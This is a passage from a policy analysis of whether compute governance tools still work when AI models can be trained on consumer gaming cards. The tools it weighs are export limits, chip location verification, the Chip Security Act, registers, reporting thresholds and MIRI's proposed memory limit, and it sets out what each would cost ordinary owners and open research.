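| Location verification | Roughly where an exported data-centre chip is | All of it | Tighter export controls |
| Registers of chip ownership | Who holds a listed chip | All of it, in the main US bill | Tighter export controls; international cap |
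| Registration of large clusters | Which sites exceed a speed limit | Up to 37 RTX 5090s in one cluster, in the MIRI proposal | International cap, especially at 10^24 FLOP |
| Reporting duties set by training compute | What the developer reports | None in law | International cap |

With no new limits, none of these rules is under much strain, because a developer who uses gaming cards has little reason to hide.

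### Export limits by chip type

Export limits would fail first because buyers can legally get around them. Chinese companies reportedly bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in a year, and cards below the limits needed no licence. Stricter limits on data-centre chips would give more buyers a reason to settle for gaming cards.

Congress is preparing such limits. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling chips as capable as its Blackwell data-centre processors to China for at least 18 months, and would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The RTX 5090 is also from the Blackwell generation, so the effect on gaming cards will depend on how the final text defines the banned chips.

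One possible repair is to base the limits on properties that matter more for large training runs. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, suggest that export controls could consider a server's internal networking equipment and a chip's memory bandwidth and latency. Such a test would distinguish training hardware from gaming hardware better than TPP does, but it would also let more gaming cards through. The Bureau of Industry and Security used connection speed in its 2022 rule and dropped it a year later.

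### Location verification

In the simplest form of location verification, a trusted server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies within 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 kilometres. Network delays only make it seem further away, so the limit holds as long as the reply comes from that chip. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring buildings.

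Officials also can't learn how a card is being used from its location. If every gaming card had this feature, they could learn that 16,200 of them were in American homes, but not that they were training one model together. US officials made the same objection in 2000 to a device that would have reported back from exported computers.

#### The Chip Security Act

No US law requires location verification yet, but one probably will soon. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August would have required that, before export, every covered chip have a mechanism for location verification.

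The sponsors later relaxed this requirement. Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June for the House's annual defence bill, would accept several alternatives, including periodic audits at the buyer's site and regular statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips. It does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, or any location check that would need physical changes to the hardware.

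By July the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and a third bill, on chip-making equipment, were due to go into the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), more cautiously called it a significant endorsement of measures that committee members wanted in the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but on 4 December it had not yet released the final text of this one.

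Huizenga's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirements. If the final act keeps that deadline and becomes law in December 2026, those requirements would apply by December 2027. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, so the process could last until the end of 2030. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) calls these deadlines far too long. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move chips before the inspectors arrive. That is a fair reading, although the department could still choose to inspect without warning.

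A larger gap for this forecast is that Huizenga's text excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, including the RTX 5090, which the export rules cover. It also excludes every chip inside the United States. It would tag far fewer chips than Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, has called for. According to Faisal, she told a hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

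#### Tracking by Nvidia

Nvidia has moved to track chips without waiting for the law. On 30 November 2026, it said that neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates location from communication delays and data that servers report about themselves. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

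EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tracking system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if all of them were B300s, they would make up only about 0.6 per cent of the world's roughly 40 million H100-equivalents. The requirement does not apply to gaming cards in homes or Chinese workshops.

The announcement does weaken the industry's claim that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not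 confirm this and had put nothing in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100s. Such software has not been tested against an uncooperative owner.

### Registers of chips and clusters

Officials could use a register of chip ownership to find out who holds a chip, which a location check does not show. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of covered chips with the location and current user of each. Like the rest of the bill, the record would exclude consumer hardware. Under tighter export controls, officials could know where every newly exported AI chip was and still miss a training run on 10,000 refitted RTX 5090s.

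Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in 2027 to require licences for operating advanced graphics processors, with a check before a chip could connect, Newsroom America reports. If that bill covered gaming cards, it would give the government a power over computers in private homes that no current proposal includes.

A register of clusters, like the one in the MIRI proposal, lists sites instead of chips, so it can cover gaming cards without listing every owner. Training with 10^24 FLOP in six months would take 1,020 RTX 5090s. A warehouse holding that many would have more than 27 times the proposal's limit of 37, and its owner would have to register it. But the register contains only clusters that owners declare or inspectors find. Under an international cap, it would fail first for training runs of about 10^24 FLOP, which are large enough to break the proposed ban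 but small enough for a few people to organise.

### Reporting duties

Training compute thresholds cover consumer hardware because they count every operation, whichever chip performs it. Their weakness is that officials mostly rely on the developer to report the total. Officials can check that figure against the cloud company's records when the training runs in a data centre, but there may be no such company when it runs on graphics cards owned by thousands of people.

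A training run may have no obvious developer. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which a community supplies the computers and nobody is in charge. A law that requires "the provider" to notify the European Commission works for distributed training but may not work for decentralised training. This problem is theoretical so far. Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralised training system in 2025, and Pluralis, which ran the best-documented run on gaming cards, chose the participants and supplied 44 of the machines.

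Reporting duties are therefore likely to work longest as a way to learn about large training runs. But they may lose their value sooner as better algorithms produce the same abilities with less compute on any hardware.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter, which picks out models that deserve a closer look. They give several reasons:

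- Training compute tends to rise with a model's abilities, and therefore with the harm it could do.
- Developers can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training begins.
- A developer who uses less compute to stay below a threshold will generally get a less capable model.
- Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without learning a developer's secrets.
- It is proportional to cost, so a threshold mostly spares small developers.

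Consumer hardware affects only the last two reasons, because the first three do not depend on who owns the chips. No cloud company can check a run on privately owned cards, and volunteers who lend their PCs can give a small organisation far more compute than it could afford.

Heim and Koessler want thresholds to serve as a first filter, not to determine which safety measures a developer must take. Those measures should depend mainly on tests of what the model can do, which are a better guide to risk but come too late for the first filter. They also accept that thresholds will need revision. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because it brings more small developers above the threshold.

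In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, policy writer Dean Ball argues that thresholds are unworkable in the long run because governments will have to keep raising them to spare small companies, while improvements in efficiency move dangerous abilities into smaller models. He points out that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on some important tests. Training compute is an even poorer guide to the abilities of models that improve by spending longer on each answer.

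Decentralised training adds to Ball's doubts because each data centre might handle only part of a run. Rules that make data centres check their customers' identities usually apply only to customers who use a lot of compute, so they could miss a developer who splits a run across several sites. Ball considers training on millions of personal devices unlikely and is mainly concerned with data-centre chips. He accepts thresholds as a temporary way to reach the few largest companies, but not as a basis for costly duties. He would rather have governments prepare for capable AI than try to control its development, because he thinks control would lead developers to hide their work.

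Ball agrees with Heim and Koessler that a threshold is a reasonable way to find the leading developers today. They disagree about how long it will work and how much a law should rely on it. Consumer hardware does little to settle their disagreement, because training runs on gaming cards are still so far below the thresholds. The speed of algorithmic progress matters more, and the faster estimates favour Ball's view.

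Kryś and colleagues describe problems that remain even if officials know about a training run. If no one controls the network, a government may have no one to order to stop the run, and the network could replace any machine that left. Cheap access to other people's computers could also spread advanced abilities to many more developers, especially through later training. Cloud companies would have to share information to recognise a run that used several of them.

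They still expect computing power to matter. Low-communication training changes where developers can use their chips but not how many they need, and the largest companies can adopt any improvement themselves. Progress since 2025 supports this. Prime Intellect aimed to train a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. Covenant-72B, finished in 2026, only matched a model from 2023.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* argues that governments need not worry yet. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments can watch those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already collect data on how customers use their machines. Long-distance fibre connections would also be hard to hide. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, said the internet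 was too slow and unreliable for training a frontier model on ordinary computers.

This argument is convincing for frontier models, which are far out of reach of gaming cards, but weaker for a fixed limit. A treaty that bans runs of 10^24 FLOP has to cover far more possible organisers than a dozen companies, and a list of data-centre owners would not include someone with 1,600 gaming cards. Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning could make training harder to monitor because it needs less communication. Since then, 14 Macs in four cities have generated all the answers for one reinforcement learning run.

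### A limit on memory

MIRI concluded in 2026 that a developer could exceed training limits using only clusters below its proposed registration threshold, although the cost would rise steeply with the size of the run. To address this, MIRI proposed the 1,280 GB memory limit, which applies even to clusters below the speed limit. MIRI estimates that this limit would nearly double the cost of evading the rules for a frontier-scale run and require five times as many separate sites, giving inspectors and informants more chances to discover them.

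The memory limit allows 1,280 ÷ 32, or 40, gaming cards with 32 GB, such as the RTX 5090. The number allowed by the speed limit depends on how officials measure speed. MIRI gives the limit both as 15,840 trillion FLOP/s and as a TPP of 253,440. These are equivalent for an H100, but TPP overstates a gaming card's training speed:

253,440 ÷ 6,700 ≈ 37 cards, by TPP

15,840 ÷ 210 ≈ 75 cards, by speed in the usual training mode

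The new memory limit doesn't reduce the number of RTX 5090s allowed if officials use TPP, but it cuts that number almost by half if they use training speed. The table uses TPP and shows that the limit has much more effect on some other devices.

| Device | Memory | Allowed by the memory limit | Allowed by the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 80 | 70 |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 53 | 111 |
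| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 53 | 47 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 40 | 37 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation card) | 96 GB | 13 | 31 |
| Mac Studio | 512 GB | 2 | about 500 |

The memory limit matters most for workstation cards, older gaming cards and Macs. Tightening the rule here is sensible because memory is the main obstacle to training large models on consumer hardware. However, the limit could also cover machines with little computing power. A small company might connect three of the largest Mac Studios to run a language model privately, and these would count as a registered cluster if the treaty treated them as AI chips. Together they perform about half as many operations per second as one RTX 5090.

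MIRI's wording also needs to be consistent. The proposed definition uses the term "accelerator memory", but MIRI's explanation uses "high-bandwidth memory", which normally means a type of stacked memory used in data-centre chips. Gaming cards use a different type, so the new limit would not apply to them under the narrower reading.

Neither limit helps officials find cards spread across separate homes, because each home is far below both limits. MIRI thinks other measures would make a secret operation very unlikely to succeed, but it is referring to an operation with tens of thousands of sites that technicians must visit. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,600 cards would need far fewer people.

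### Other repairs and their costs

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the MIRI paper that proposed the memory limit, also recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting. These measures differ greatly in how much they would burden people who have nothing to do with large training runs.

**Whistleblower protection** places no burden on ordinary owners and requires no data about them. MIRI's treaty would reward and protect researchers who report illegal training. This works best for large projects, because each additional engineer, technician or supplier might report them. It works less well against a small, loyal group, or in a country whose government supports the project.

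**Forensic accounting** is similarly narrow because investigators look for spending that a company cannot explain. Buying the cards for a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $14 million at October 2026 prices, but if volunteers already owned the cards, investigators would find no unusual spending. This gap matters less than it first appears because volunteers are hard to recruit in secret.

**Inspections** suit warehouses and business premises, but in homes they would be intrusive and reveal little. A treaty could limit them to sites where there is specific evidence, such as an unusual electrical load or a report from an employee. Even then, inspectors would sometimes find something harmless, like a gaming café with 71 RTX 5080s, which would exceed the MIRI proposal's speed limit.

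**Sales records** could be limited to cards with at least 24 GB of memory. If those make up 2 to 5 per cent of the 35 million desktop cards sold in an average year, shops would have to record 0.7 to 1.75 million sales a year. The 1,620 cards needed for a 10^24 FLOP training run at home would be at most about 0.2 per cent of those sales. Officials would have the names of around a million law-abiding buyers a year and no obvious way to identify the few who were preparing such a run. They would also have no records of the 4 to 11 million such cards already sold. The new records would go out of date as owners resold their cards, as miners did in 2022.

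**Conditions on bulk purchases** would avoid most of this. A dealer could identify anyone who buys more than a few dozen high-memory cards and ask what they are for, much as IAPS wanted exporters to do. The rule would affect PC builders, film studios and universities, which already deal with suppliers as businesses, but not most gamers. It would be most useful under tighter export controls, where workshops need a steady supply of cards, and could help under a cap. Dealers would need to share records to notice a buyer who split purchases among them, and smaller resellers might not comply.

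**Limits built into cards** would affect the most people. Nvidia's mining limiter lasted 14 months, and AI training would be harder to detect than mining. A limit strict enough to stop large runs would also stop students from training small models. Small memory and slow connections have been more effective limits, but they also keep larger models out of reach for hobbyists and researchers who cannot afford data-centre chips.

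Location checks for every gaming card would be even less worthwhile. Each card would have to report regularly to its maker or a government, which could then track a household's computer for years. If cards had to check in before working, they would fail for people without a reliable connection. Officials would learn which country a card was in, which could help them find smuggled cards but not training runs.

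The burden of any rule that covers facilities smaller than large data centres would fall partly on open research. Ball notes that most universities have at best a few hundred graphics processors, shared by staff and students. Many would have to register under the MIRI proposal, and combining several universities' machines would attract more scrutiny. Kryś and colleagues see benefits in decentralised training that strict rules could prevent. People could contribute private data without handing it to an AI company, and communities could build models that a few large companies do not control.

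With no new limits, these costs are hard to justify for a 1 per cent chance of an unnoticed run. The case is stronger under an international cap of 10^24 FLOP, where the chance is about 11 per cent and a single violation could undermine other countries' trust in the agreement. Even then, whistleblower protection, forensic accounting and checks on bulk buyers would be better targeted than a register of every gaming card, because they would put pressure on the organisers of a large run and leave most owners alone.
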